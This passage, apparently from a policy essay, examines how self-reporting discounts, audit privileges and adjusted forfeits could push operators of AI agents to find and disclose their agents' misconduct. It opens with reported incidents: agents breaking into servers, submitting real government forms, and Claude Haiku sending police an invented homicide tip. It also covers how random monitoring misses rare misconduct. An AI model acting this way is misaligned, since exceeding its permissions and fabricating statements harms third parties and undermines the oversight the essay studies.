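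### Visa forms and a false tip about a murder

On October 9, Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data without the required token or fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name any of the organizations, partly at their request. It considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

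Two days later, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The agents used the live site after practice versions failed to load.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best documented of the October cases. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

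The website marked the tip as spam, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting could have shortened it by at most nine or ten days. By then, Anthropic had already published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts, but it had been looking for break-ins, which don't look much like a short message in a web form.

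| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Claude's first three break-ins | April onwards | Anthropic | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic | August | September 9 |
| Wiki incident | About two months, including June | Apparently the wiki's moderators | OpenAI did not say | September 4 |
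| False tip to police | July 18 | Anthropic | September 28 | October 9 |

### How much of the activity anyone checked

The companies give few figures for how much of their agents' activity they monitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before the July incidents, the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. Anthropic has since introduced a system that blocks suspicious actions during tests and extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. OpenAI says the review system in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face breach, but that system wasn't running in the tests involved.

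Random sampling can easily miss rare misconduct. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. An operator could therefore review thousands of transcripts in good faith, find nothing and conclude that its agents behaved well.

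Anthropic offers a simpler explanation than companies choosing not to know. It says it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration to contain its models. A company that believes its agents can't reach anyone has little reason to check whether they have harmed anyone. The checks Anthropic did make could also fail. It found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, and that one of its newer types of monitor would have missed the most serious of the July incidents.

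### What disclosure cost

Some of the largest disruptions came from finding the problems rather than disclosing them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the Hugging Face breach. Both companies would have faced much of this disruption even if they had fixed the problems in secret.

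Anthropic faced further demands after going public. On August 10, eleven days after its first account, the US congressman Greg Casar led a request for more information. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office asked which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Casar could ask about that number only because Anthropic had published it. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. After the wiki incident, he promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

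The White House responded to Anthropic's October report with an order to the whole AI industry. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes it as a directive to secure AI systems. According to Cross, a new White House task force also told companies to disclose unauthorized behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional".

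Reactions depended on how each company had handled its incident, so a company could limit the harm to itself by behaving well afterward. Critics of Anthropic complained about delays and missing details, while critics of OpenAI complained that it had hidden the wiki incident. Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day OpenAI came forward that he saw no malicious intent.

### Why the companies came forward

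Whatever reporting laws required, OpenAI and Anthropic had no deposit to lose if a break-in was proved, and their legal liability was unsettled. Arlen's theory implies that companies should look for misconduct and report it more willingly under these conditions than under a strict rule. The two companies did report a good deal, which fits the theory, but they might have done so under any liability rule because reputation matters far more to them.

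OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face breach secret, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The wiki incident became public through outside researchers and employees who talked to a journalist. Bot Mutiny cites reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time.

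Anthropic's July disclosure is harder to explain by the risk of exposure, because the victims seemed unaware of the incidents. But OpenAI's announcement had made the subject urgent, and other companies could expect questions about their own tests. Coming second also let Anthropic compare itself favourably with OpenAI. It pointed out that it had found the incidents through its own review and that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not exploited a novel flaw to escape. Anthropic's September account was much less flattering, and no victim forced the company to publish it. By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, so METR might have reached the same conclusions anyway. But Anthropic had chosen to grant that access, which is some evidence that it wanted more than good publicity.

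Government pressure may have influenced the October report. Anthropic published it five days after the White House task force was formed, and the agencies Anthropic had notified could have spoken to journalists themselves. The order to disclose came after the report, so it may explain later disclosures but not this one.

As with the older industries, nobody has observed the same companies with and without a strict rule. Even a comparison before and after a new liability law would be hard to interpret, because the models are changing quickly and every company has known what to search for since the events of July. The companies in these cases are also unusual. Journalists and members of Congress follow Anthropic closely, but a wholesaler is unlikely to receive letters about its AI purchasing agent.

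### The incidents that nobody sees

The public knows about an incident only if an outsider discovered it or the company revealed it. The best evidence for testing the theory would be incidents that a company found and kept quiet about, and these are missing from the record. Google's case would have been one of them if a newspaper hadn't asked. There are also incidents that nobody has found. Claude's fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript all along.

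The two victims that Anthropic reached about its first three break-ins had noticed nothing. This makes it hard to estimate how many incidents went unnoticed by both the company and its victims. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a large overlap suggests that they have caught most of the population. The same method could be applied to incidents by counting how many were noticed by both the company and the victims. With no overlap, however, it sets no upper limit on the number that both missed.

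The gaps also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic has disclosed more break-ins than Google, but it searched 481 million transcripts and reported what it found. Google's case became public because a journalist called. If a marketplace based its deposits on the number of published incidents, Anthropic would pay more than Google because it had looked for incidents and disclosed them.

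## Discounts for operators who report themselves

If a marketplace raised an operator's deposit for every published incident, operators would publish fewer incidents. The marketplace could instead charge operators less for wrongs they report themselves than for wrongs that others find. Regulators have offered such *self-reporting discounts* for decades, mostly to companies that confess to pollution, bribery or price-fixing.

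### How little a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount has to be. In their model, an authority examines people at random and fines anyone who has done harm. A wrongdoer can take that chance, or can confess and pay a smaller penalty for certain. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *s* the penalty for those who are caught and *r* the penalty for those who confess, the wrongdoer will confess if

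*r* ≤ *ps*.

If an operator loses its whole stake when others establish a wrong, the forfeit for reporting can therefore be at most *gS*. The wholesaler loses only €20,000 per lie. If outsiders would discover one in ten of the lies it knows about, it would report a lie only if reporting cost €2,000 or less, a discount of 90%.

Such a discount doesn't make misconduct more attractive if *r* equals *ps*, because the average penalty for doing harm is the same as before, so the same people do it. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess. For example, a marketplace with 1,000 operators, 100 of whom have misconduct to hide, might spend €100,000 auditing one in five operators at €500 per audit. If those 100 confess, it can audit one in five of the other 900 for €90,000. It can't stop auditing them, because without the audits nobody would have a reason to confess.

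An operator that reports itself also exchanges an uncertain loss for a certain one. A small operator might much prefer paying €4,000 for certain to facing a one-in-five chance of losing €20,000. Such an operator would report itself for a somewhat smaller discount than the formula requires.

Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that reporting a toxic spill early may also help to limit the damage. Innes (1999) developed this idea in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*. A polluter that reports itself can start cleaning up immediately, while one that stays silent may clean up only if it is caught. Early reporting can limit some harm by AI agents too. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may be able to restore them from a backup this week but not next month.

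Private parties could offer these discounts without a new law. Kaplow and Shavell point out that their reasoning also applies to private arrangements, such as an employer's policy of treating employees more leniently if they admit to stealing.

### Reporting a wrong that nobody has looked for

The wrongdoers in this model know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real wrongdoers may not, for instance when a firm doesn't realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, the wholesaler doesn't know about its agent's misconduct until someone reads the logs.

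In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) examined firms that must pay to discover their own violations. Such a firm decides whether to investigate and then whether to correct what it finds, and a penalty that encourages it to correct violations may discourage it from investigating. A regulator could solve this problem, they showed, by basing the fine on how thoroughly the firm had investigated. Because regulators often can't observe that, Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered other bases for the fine, including whether the firm had disclosed the violation itself.

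The following example shows what a discount can do by itself. An operator has a stake of 100. It loses the whole stake for each established wrong and must replace it each time. Outsiders find one wrong in five. The operator's agent commits five wrongs if the operator doesn't look for them and three if it does. Looking costs *M* and uncovers half of the wrongs the agent still commits.

If the operator never looks, it expects to lose 5 × 1/5 × 100 = 100. If it looks, it finds and reports 1.5 wrongs on average, which cost it 150 with no discount. Outsiders find one in five of the other 1.5, which costs another 30, so the total is 180 + *M*. With an 80% discount, each reported wrong costs 20, and the total falls to 60 + *M*.

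| What the operator does | Wrongs | Expected cost without a discount | Expected cost with an 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Looks, reports and prevents two wrongs | 3 | 180 + *M* | 60 + *M* |
| Looks and reports but prevents none | 5 | 300 + *M* | 100 + *M* |

With the discount, the operator will look whenever *M* is less than 40. If each wrong does 20 of harm, this is the right limit, because the two prevented wrongs would have done 40 of harm. The discount works well here because a wrong costs the operator 20 on average whether or not it turns up in the logs, so the liability enhancement effect disappears and the deterrent effect remains.

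An operator that could fix the fault silently would also pay 60 + *M*, so it wouldn't need the discount to look for the fault. The marketplace would therefore have to set the forfeit for reporting slightly below 20 to give the operator a reason to report itself.

When findings might leak, the discount affects whether the operator looks. Suppose the chance that others discover a wrong rises from one in five to one in two once the operator has written it up. Looking and keeping quiet would then cost 1.5 × 50 + 30 = 105, plus *M*, so without a discount the operator would rather not look. With a forfeit of 20 for reported wrongs, it would look and report.

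The marketplace could easily make the discount too small. An operator that has already written up a wrong would report it if the forfeit were 50 or less, because *g* is now one half. But if the marketplace charged 50, looking and reporting would cost 105 + *M*, and an operator that foresaw this would never look. To encourage looking, the marketplace has to base the discount on the chance that outsiders would have found the wrong if the operator had never looked.

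### When looking prevents nothing

In the last row of the table, looking doesn't reduce the number of wrongs. This could happen if the fault lies in a model that the operator can't retrain or replace. At 100 + *M*, the operator would be willing to report a wrong it happened to know about but has no reason to search for others.

A deeper discount can restore that reason. If *M* is 10, the forfeit for a reported wrong must fall below 16, because the operator reports 2.5 wrongs on average and must save at least 4 on each. But at 16 the operator pays only 90 in forfeits for 100 of harm. Victims may not be fully compensated, and the operator will use its agent somewhat more than it would if it paid for all the harm.

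Innes's point about early repair can remove this difficulty. If an operator who reports a wrong promptly can spend 4 on repairs and reduce the harm from 20 to 8, the marketplace can charge 8 for a reported wrong. The operator then pays 12 in all. Looking costs 2.5 × 12 + 50 = 80, plus *M*, which is worthwhile for the operator if *M* is less than 20. The operator also pays for all the remaining harm. A deep discount is therefore easier to justify for deleted files than for a leaked trade secret, which nobody can make secret again.

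### What US agencies offer

The oldest of the main American schemes is the leniency programme for price-fixing, which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division introduced in 1978 and substantially revised in 1993. Only the first member of a cartel to qualify escapes prosecution, and since 2022 it has also had to report promptly after discovering the offence.

The EPA's 2000 audit policy divides a penalty into one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another based on what the company gained from it. A company that meets all the conditions pays none of the first part, although the EPA may still collect the second. The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, generally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a recurrence. If it found the violation by chance rather than through an audit or a compliance system, the first part is reduced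 by only 75%, so companies have a modest incentive to look for violations.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first enforcement policy covering all corporate crimes except antitrust offences. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct in time, cooperates fully and remedies the misconduct. The company must still give up any profits it made from it. Aggravating circumstances, such as certain earlier convictions, can make a company ineligible.

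| Scheme | Best outcome for a company that reports | Smaller benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust leniency | No prosecution, for the first qualifying member of the cartel | Later members may earn credit for cooperating |
| EPA audit policy | No penalty for the seriousness of the violation | 75% off that penalty without systematic discovery |
| Justice Department policy, 2026 | No prosecution, but the company gives up its gains | 50% to 75% off the fine for a "near miss", and up to 50% for other companies |

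A "near miss" is a company that reported in good faith but narrowly failed to meet the conditions, or one with aggravating circumstances. The reductions are calculated from the low end of the range in the US sentencing guidelines.

The technology company Bosch was the first to avoid prosecution under the new policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*, and agreed to pay $36 million over allegations that it had improperly exported products to the Chinese company Huawei. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that Campus Eye Management later became the first healthcare company to avoid prosecution under the policy. The government is also extending discounts to civil cases. Appel (2026), in *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*, describes a pilot that may let healthcare companies pay less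 than half the usual amount for false claims against the government if they report themselves.

Operators of AI agents may need to understand these policies too. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use advanced AI. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors will ask whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. The guidance creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular method of record-keeping. But it does address record-keeping, which a discount for reporting leaves out, and an operator that keeps no logs has nothing to report.

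### Rewards for companies that wait

The Justice Department has also become more generous to companies that don't come forward. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. In 2016, a company that disclosed foreign bribery but didn't qualify to escape prosecution could get up to 50% off its fine, while one that cooperated only after being caught could get up to 25%. In 2023, the department raised these limits to 75% and 50% and applied them to other crimes.

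In 2016, a company facing a fine of 100 would have paid 50 if it reported and 75 if it waited and was caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, reporting was therefore cheaper only if the company's chance of being caught was above two in three. The 2023 limits lowered that threshold to one in two, because the company would pay 25 if it reported and 50 if it waited and was caught. Under the 2026 policy, a company that reports but gets only 50% off for a near miss saves nothing on its fine compared with one that waits, is caught and earns the maximum reduction. These calculations leave out the other advantages of reporting, such as avoiding an outside monitor.

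Andrews and colleagues found that no company that settled a foreign bribery case under the 2023 policy without a timely, voluntary disclosure got the maximum discount of 50%. Two of these companies still got 45%. The chemical company Albemarle waited about nine months to report, which prosecutors considered too long, and the aviation company AAR came forward after the press and another source had reported the problem.

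### What a confession costs besides the penalty

Reporting may still harm a company that escapes a fine. Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on whether to report, list the possible consequences as repayment of gains, legal fees, disruption, bad publicity and lawsuits by others. They say that some companies therefore keep quiet, fix the problem and prepare to cooperate if the government finds out.

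One can add these costs to the rule. Let *L* be everything else that the operator loses once a wrong becomes known. Reporting costs *r* + *L*, while silence costs *g*(*S* + *L*) on average, so the operator reports only if

*r* ≤ *gS* − (1 − *g*)*L*.

For a company that could escape prosecution by reporting, *r* is zero. If the full fine is $100 million, the company would pay $50 million if it were caught and then cooperated. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would report only if its other losses were at most $12.5 million. If the department gave no credit to companies that waited, the limit would be $25 million. Credit for late cooperation helps prosecutors with cases they have already discovered, but it makes companies less likely to report the cases prosecutors haven't discovered.

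A false quote earned the wholesaler €8,000, which it might have to repay to the supplier. With a forfeit of €20,000 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the formula gives an *r* of minus €5,200, so the marketplace would have to pay the wholesaler €5,200 to confess. For the wholesaler to repay the supplier willingly, even with no further penalty, the forfeit for an unreported lie would have to be at least €72,000, well above the whole €50,000 stake. When the stake is too small, no discount is enough to make the wholesaler confess unless it may keep some of what it gained.

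Lawsuits create a similar problem, and the marketplace controls only some of them. It could require suppliers, in its terms, to accept a payment from the stake as full settlement of a reported wrong, but it can't bind the other four marketplaces where the wholesaler uses the same agent. Congress faced this difficulty with cartels, whose victims can normally sue for three times their losses. Under a 2004 law, which Congress made permanent in 2020, a company that has antitrust leniency and helps the victims pays only for the harm from its own sales, without the tripling.

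### What cartels show about discounts

The best evidence that discounts can work comes from the 1993 change in antitrust leniency. Nobody can count secret cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred its effects from the timing of government cases over 20 years. Discoveries should jump soon after the change if leniency helps expose cartels, then fall below their old level if it also deters new ones. The cases fitted this pattern, and Miller estimated that leniency had lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the government detected them by 62%.

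These estimated effects are large, but they depend on a model of how cartels form and break up, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have contributed. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but are less realistic. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) had participants act as firms that could agree on prices. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. Only rewards for reporting led participants to report cartels systematically and brought prices down.

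Two differences make leniency more effective against a cartel than against a lone operator. Cartel members already know about their offence, so these results are weak evidence of whether a discount would persuade an operator to look for misconduct. Each member must also worry that another will confess first, which would bring *g* close to one for the rest. The wholesaler doesn't face that pressure because it has no accomplice who could confess.

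Operators that use the same faulty model are in a somewhat similar position, because a report by one gives suppliers a reason to check the others. A marketplace could encourage quick reporting by giving the largest discount to the first operator that reports a shared fault. This would favour large operators with staff to read logs, so it might be fairer to give the other operators a few weeks after the first report to check their own agents and still qualify for the discount.

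Rewarding confessions is riskier when an operator acted alone. In a cartel case, a government can use the other members' fines to pay the member that confesses. If a marketplace paid the wholesaler €5,200 for each lie it admitted, the wholesaler could profit by lying and then reporting the lies.

### Trivial reports and other abuses

An operator might report harmless slips to look honest while concealing serious misconduct. The companies that used the EPA's policy disclosed paperwork violations more readily than illegal emissions. Reports also take time to process. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if the authority examines one person in five, inviting reports saves money only when an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a report. The difference may not be that large when an agent misstates a delivery date by a day.

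Kaplow and Shavell also show that an authority should examine people who admit to something minor almost as often as people who admit to nothing, because some will be hiding something worse. Consider a marketplace that charges operators 5 for reporting a minor wrong, 20 for reporting a serious one and 100 for lying about either. Under their scheme, it would audit 20% of the operators that report nothing, about 16% of those that report a minor wrong and none of those that report a serious one. An operator that disguised a serious wrong as a minor one would then pay 20 on average, the same as if it had told the truth.

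Waiting is harder to prevent, because an operator often knows more than the marketplace about how close others are to discovering a wrong. If the wholesaler could claim an 80% discount until a supplier proved the lie, it would withhold its findings and report only when somebody started asking questions. With a stake of 100 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, reporting immediately would cost 20, while waiting would cost 1/5 × 20 = 4 on average. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount should be large for those who confess when the authority has little evidence and small once it has a lot.

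Even with a strict deadline, operators would not report the wrongs that are least likely to be discovered. If reporting means forfeiting 20, an operator that sees a 30% chance of discovery would report, but one that sees a 5% chance would not. The marketplace would therefore hear mostly about wrongs it was fairly likely to learn of anyway. It could lower the forfeit to 5 to hear about the rest, but then operators facing a 30% chance would also pay only 5 for wrongs that used to cost them 30 on average.

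A discount for self-reporting can make misconduct cheaper and, in the extreme case, profitable. If the wholesaler could keep the €8,000 from each false quote and pay €2,000 to confess, it would earn €6,000 each time with no risk. The American schemes guard against this by recovering gains and by restricting or refusing benefits to repeat offenders. But a rule against repeat offenders also gives an operator that has confessed once a reason to hide its next offence.

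The marketplace also has to decide what counts as a repeat offence by an AI agent. A single fault might cause the agent to tell ten lies in a month. If each lie is a separate offence, the wholesaler could lose the discount after the first, even though it has found the one fault behind them all and can fix it. A more sensible rule would allow the discount for every wrong caused by a newly reported fault, and refuse it if the same fault causes more wrongs after the operator claims to have fixed it.

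### Defining "before others find it"

A stake contract needs a precise rule for when a report is early enough to earn the discount. The Justice Department's conditions offer a starting point. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the company must report the misconduct before the department knows about it and before an "imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation", and must have had no existing duty to disclose it to the department. The Criminal Division's previous policy also required the company to report reasonably promptly and to prove that it had.

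A marketplace can replace the vague idea of an imminent threat with a recorded event. Under Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, for instance, a user who suspects a violation files a formal challenge. A contract could give the full discount only if the operator's report arrived before any challenge, complaint or request for logs about the same fault. The condition should refer to the fault rather than the individual wrong. Otherwise, after one supplier complained about a false quote, the wholesaler could rush to report the other nine false quotes and get the full discount for them.

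An operator may not know that someone has already complained. AAR reported its misconduct before it learned that the government was aware of it, but prosecutors still didn't treat the disclosure as voluntary. If a marketplace followed that approach, an operator could never be sure that a confession would earn the discount. The marketplace could instead deny the discount only if it had already told the operator about the complaint. Some discounts would then go to operators whose misconduct was about to come out anyway, but operators would know what a report would cost them.

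An operator could remain eligible for the discount for a short time after someone complains. Under the Justice Department's policy, a company can still qualify after an employee has reported misconduct both internally and to the government, if the company comes forward as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. A marketplace could give an operator a few days to investigate after a supplier or employee raised a concern. Without that time, the operator might deny everything because it would have nothing left to gain by investigating.

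Outsiders can also discover a wrong without knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. Kaplow and Shavell observe that in such cases a confession can end the investigation, so some discount is worthwhile even though the harm is already public. The discount should shrink as the victim gathers evidence. By the time OpenAI made that link, Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, so a confession was worth less than it would have been a few days earlier.

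Deadlines that start when the operator discovers a violation create another problem. The EPA's 21-day reporting period begins when anyone working for the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. An operator with automatic monitoring might receive hundreds of warnings a day, most of them false alarms. If every warning started the reporting period, the operator would have a reason to run fewer monitors. If the period started only when a person confirmed the problem, the operator could put off confirming it.

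The marketplace could avoid asking what the operator knew by counting the time to report from the date of the wrong. It might charge 15 if the operator reports the wrong within 60 days and 20 if it reports later, as long as nobody else has found it. Operators would then save money by checking their logs often. The starting date would have mattered for Anthropic's report of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The report would have met a 21-day limit that ran from discovery, but it came more than 80 days after Claude sent the tip, so Anthropic would have paid the higher amount under the 60-day rule.

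## Immunity, privilege and forfeits adjusted for detection

A self-reporting discount protects only an operator that confesses. One that reads its logs and fixes the fault without reporting it still risks the full forfeit if its findings leak, and that risk may stop it from looking. A marketplace could remove the risk by refusing to use an operator's findings against it. Or it could allow the findings as evidence but lower the forfeit as monitoring makes misconduct easier to prove. Arlen and Kraakman analyse both approaches under the name *adjusted strict liability*. A careful operator still pays for its agent's misconduct, but looking for it no longer raises the amount the operator expects to pay for each violation.

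### Findings that can't count against the operator

*Use immunity* stops the authorities from using what a firm learns by policing itself as evidence against the firm, but they can still use it against the employees responsible. An *audit privilege* keeps the findings from everyone, so prosecutors can't use them against the employees either. Suppose the wholesaler reviews its logs and traces its agent's false quotes to a defect in the model. A supplier could rely on that review in a claim against the model's developer if the wholesaler had use immunity, but couldn't see it if the wholesaler had a privilege.

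Both rules aim to keep the chance of a penalty the same as if the firm had never monitored. In the five-wrongs example, that chance stays at one in five. A firm that monitors therefore expects to pay 3 × 1/5 × *F*, or 0.6*F*, plus *M*, compared with *F* if it doesn't monitor. This removes the liability enhancement effect, so the firm monitors whenever *M* is less than 0.4*F*. Monitoring prevents two wrongs that would have done 2*h* of harm, so the firm will be willing to spend the right amount, up to 2*h*, if *F* is 5*h*.

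The right forfeit for a false quote is therefore €40,000 if outsiders prove one lie in five, but €400,000 if they prove only one in fifty. The larger forfeit is eight times the wholesaler's €50,000 stake. If outsiders prove one lie in fifty and the wholesaler loses its whole stake for each proven lie, a lie costs it €1,000 on average, even if it refills the stake every time. It would therefore spend at most €2,000 on a review that prevented two lies, although those lies would cause €16,000 of harm.

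A deposit of €400,000 would probably keep small wholesalers off the marketplace. Companies that break the law often lack money too. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done.

### Whether the authorities can ignore what they know

A firm also has to believe the promise of immunity, and Arlen and Kraakman think few would. A brokerage that hands over a dishonest broker tells prosecutors about a crime for which the brokerage itself is liable. The prosecutors would have to ignore that information and build their case against the firm from other evidence. Similarly, if the wholesaler gave the marketplace a list of ten suppliers that had received false quotes, the marketplace might start reading the wholesaler's messages more closely, and the wholesaler would struggle to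 prove that the list was the reason.

The EPA has made a promise of this kind. It says that it doesn't request companies' voluntary audit reports to start investigations, but Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, points out that the promise isn't binding. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, 12% of firms said that regulators had used voluntarily provided audit results against them. The promise also covers only the EPA's own actions. Private groups can sue over a violation that a company has disclosed to the agency, and state regulators can bring their own cases.

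### Audit privileges in US states

Many states have tried to give companies firmer protection. Hester counts 27 that have passed laws since 1993 giving companies a privilege for environmental audits, immunity from penalties, or both. A typical privilege covers the audit report and its supporting notes and photographs. According to Arlen and Kraakman, a company generally keeps the privilege only if it promptly reports and corrects the violations it found. A privilege without immunity could therefore leave the company worse off, because it would have to disclose a violation to protect the report about it.

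Some states deal with this by also waiving penalties. TCEQ's *A Guide to the Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* describes a law that combines a privilege with an exemption from certain penalties. Oklahoma passed a law modelled on the Texas one in 2019, according to Oklahoma DEQ, the state's environmental regulator.

The EPA has opposed these laws from the start, arguing that they hide evidence of serious violations. States run many federal environmental programmes on the agency's behalf, and the EPA threatened to withhold that authority from some states. Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues noted in a memorandum to the agency's regional offices that states running these programmes must have adequate power to enforce federal requirements, and that some audit laws restricted that power. The EPA's opposition has made the privilege less reliable. The law firm Adams and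 Reese describes a Clean Air Act lawsuit in which a federal court refused to apply the Texas privilege that the defendants claimed for their emissions tests, largely because of the EPA's position.

Companies do use these laws. In 2019, Texas regulators received 2,421 notices of planned audits and 839 disclosures of violations. But these figures don't show how many of the audits would have happened anyway, and the EPA's policy, which reduces penalties but grants no privilege, drew disclosures from nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020. Hester, who has worked on disputes over audit privileges, concedes that nobody knows how much a promise of secrecy changes companies' behaviour, and proposes a field experiment to find out.

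Arlen and Kraakman prefer other remedies to a privilege because it protects guilty employees, which weakens the deterrence that makes monitoring useful, and because the government has to spend money discovering what the company already knows. They are less worried by legal scholar David Dana's objection that a privilege leads companies to spend more on audits and less on prevention. They think companies do too little policing, so they welcome some shift towards it, although a privilege favours audits over other ways of policing.

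For AI agents, the effect of the privilege depends largely on whether it covers the logs or only the review of them. If it covered the logs, suppliers could prove little. If it covered only the review, an arbitrator could still demand the logs, and the wholesaler would add little to its risk by reading them.

### What pilots get for reporting to NASA

US aviation regulators dealt with the problem of trust by having another agency receive the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it agreed to let the space agency NASA collect and analyse the reports, because NASA could keep the reporters anonymous.

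The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details and publishes what it learns about hazards. The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and its rules forbid it to use them in enforcement. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

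This much resembles use immunity, since the FAA can still act on evidence from another source, such as an air traffic controller. But a pilot who has reported also gets some protection in that case. The FAA may find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
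- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The waiver gives pilots a positive reason to report, which use immunity alone does not. In an AI version, an independent body could receive reports, remove the operators' names and warn everyone else who uses the same model. But the conditions would need some changes. A careful pilot can hope to go five years without a violation, but a wholesaler whose agent conducts thousands of negotiations probably can't. Somebody would also have to decide whether an invented quote counts as inadvertent when the agent made it up to get a lower price and nobody at the wholesaler had asked it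 to lie.

Victims are a harder problem. The aviation programme excludes accidents, so usually nobody is waiting for compensation. But the supplier in the wholesaler's case has lost €8,000 and would learn nothing from an anonymous warning about a model.

### Safe harbors for AI audits and incident reports

Several proposals for AI include a *safe harbor*, which legally protects people who meet certain conditions, but the proposals differ in whom they protect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to protect good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommend safe harbors for outside evaluators.

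Such protection would make it safer for an auditor to test the wholesaler's agent, but the wholesaler could still lose €20,000 for every false quote the auditor found. The protection would therefore help outsiders detect misconduct but would not make the wholesaler more willing to invite them in.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses giving a company immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. This goes much further than use immunity, because the company would escape liability even if the victim had independent proof. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. If OpenAI had this immunity, it could investigate such purchases freely, but the journalist couldn't sue to recover the money. Haykel also considers no-fault funds that would compensate victims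 quickly. A fund could repay the journalist, but unless the company's contributions rose with the harm its agents did, it would have little financial reason to prevent similar purchases.

Anonymity gives people who report incidents more modest protection. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. Its own form, designed as an improvement, also allows them. But an operator that describes its own agent's misconduct in useful detail may reveal its identity.

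### Lowering the forfeit as detection improves

The other approach allows the operator's findings to be used against it but adjusts the forfeit. The marketplace charges *h / p* for each established wrong, where *p* is the actual chance of detection given how the operator monitors. A wrong then costs the operator *h* on average, however much its monitoring raises *p*.

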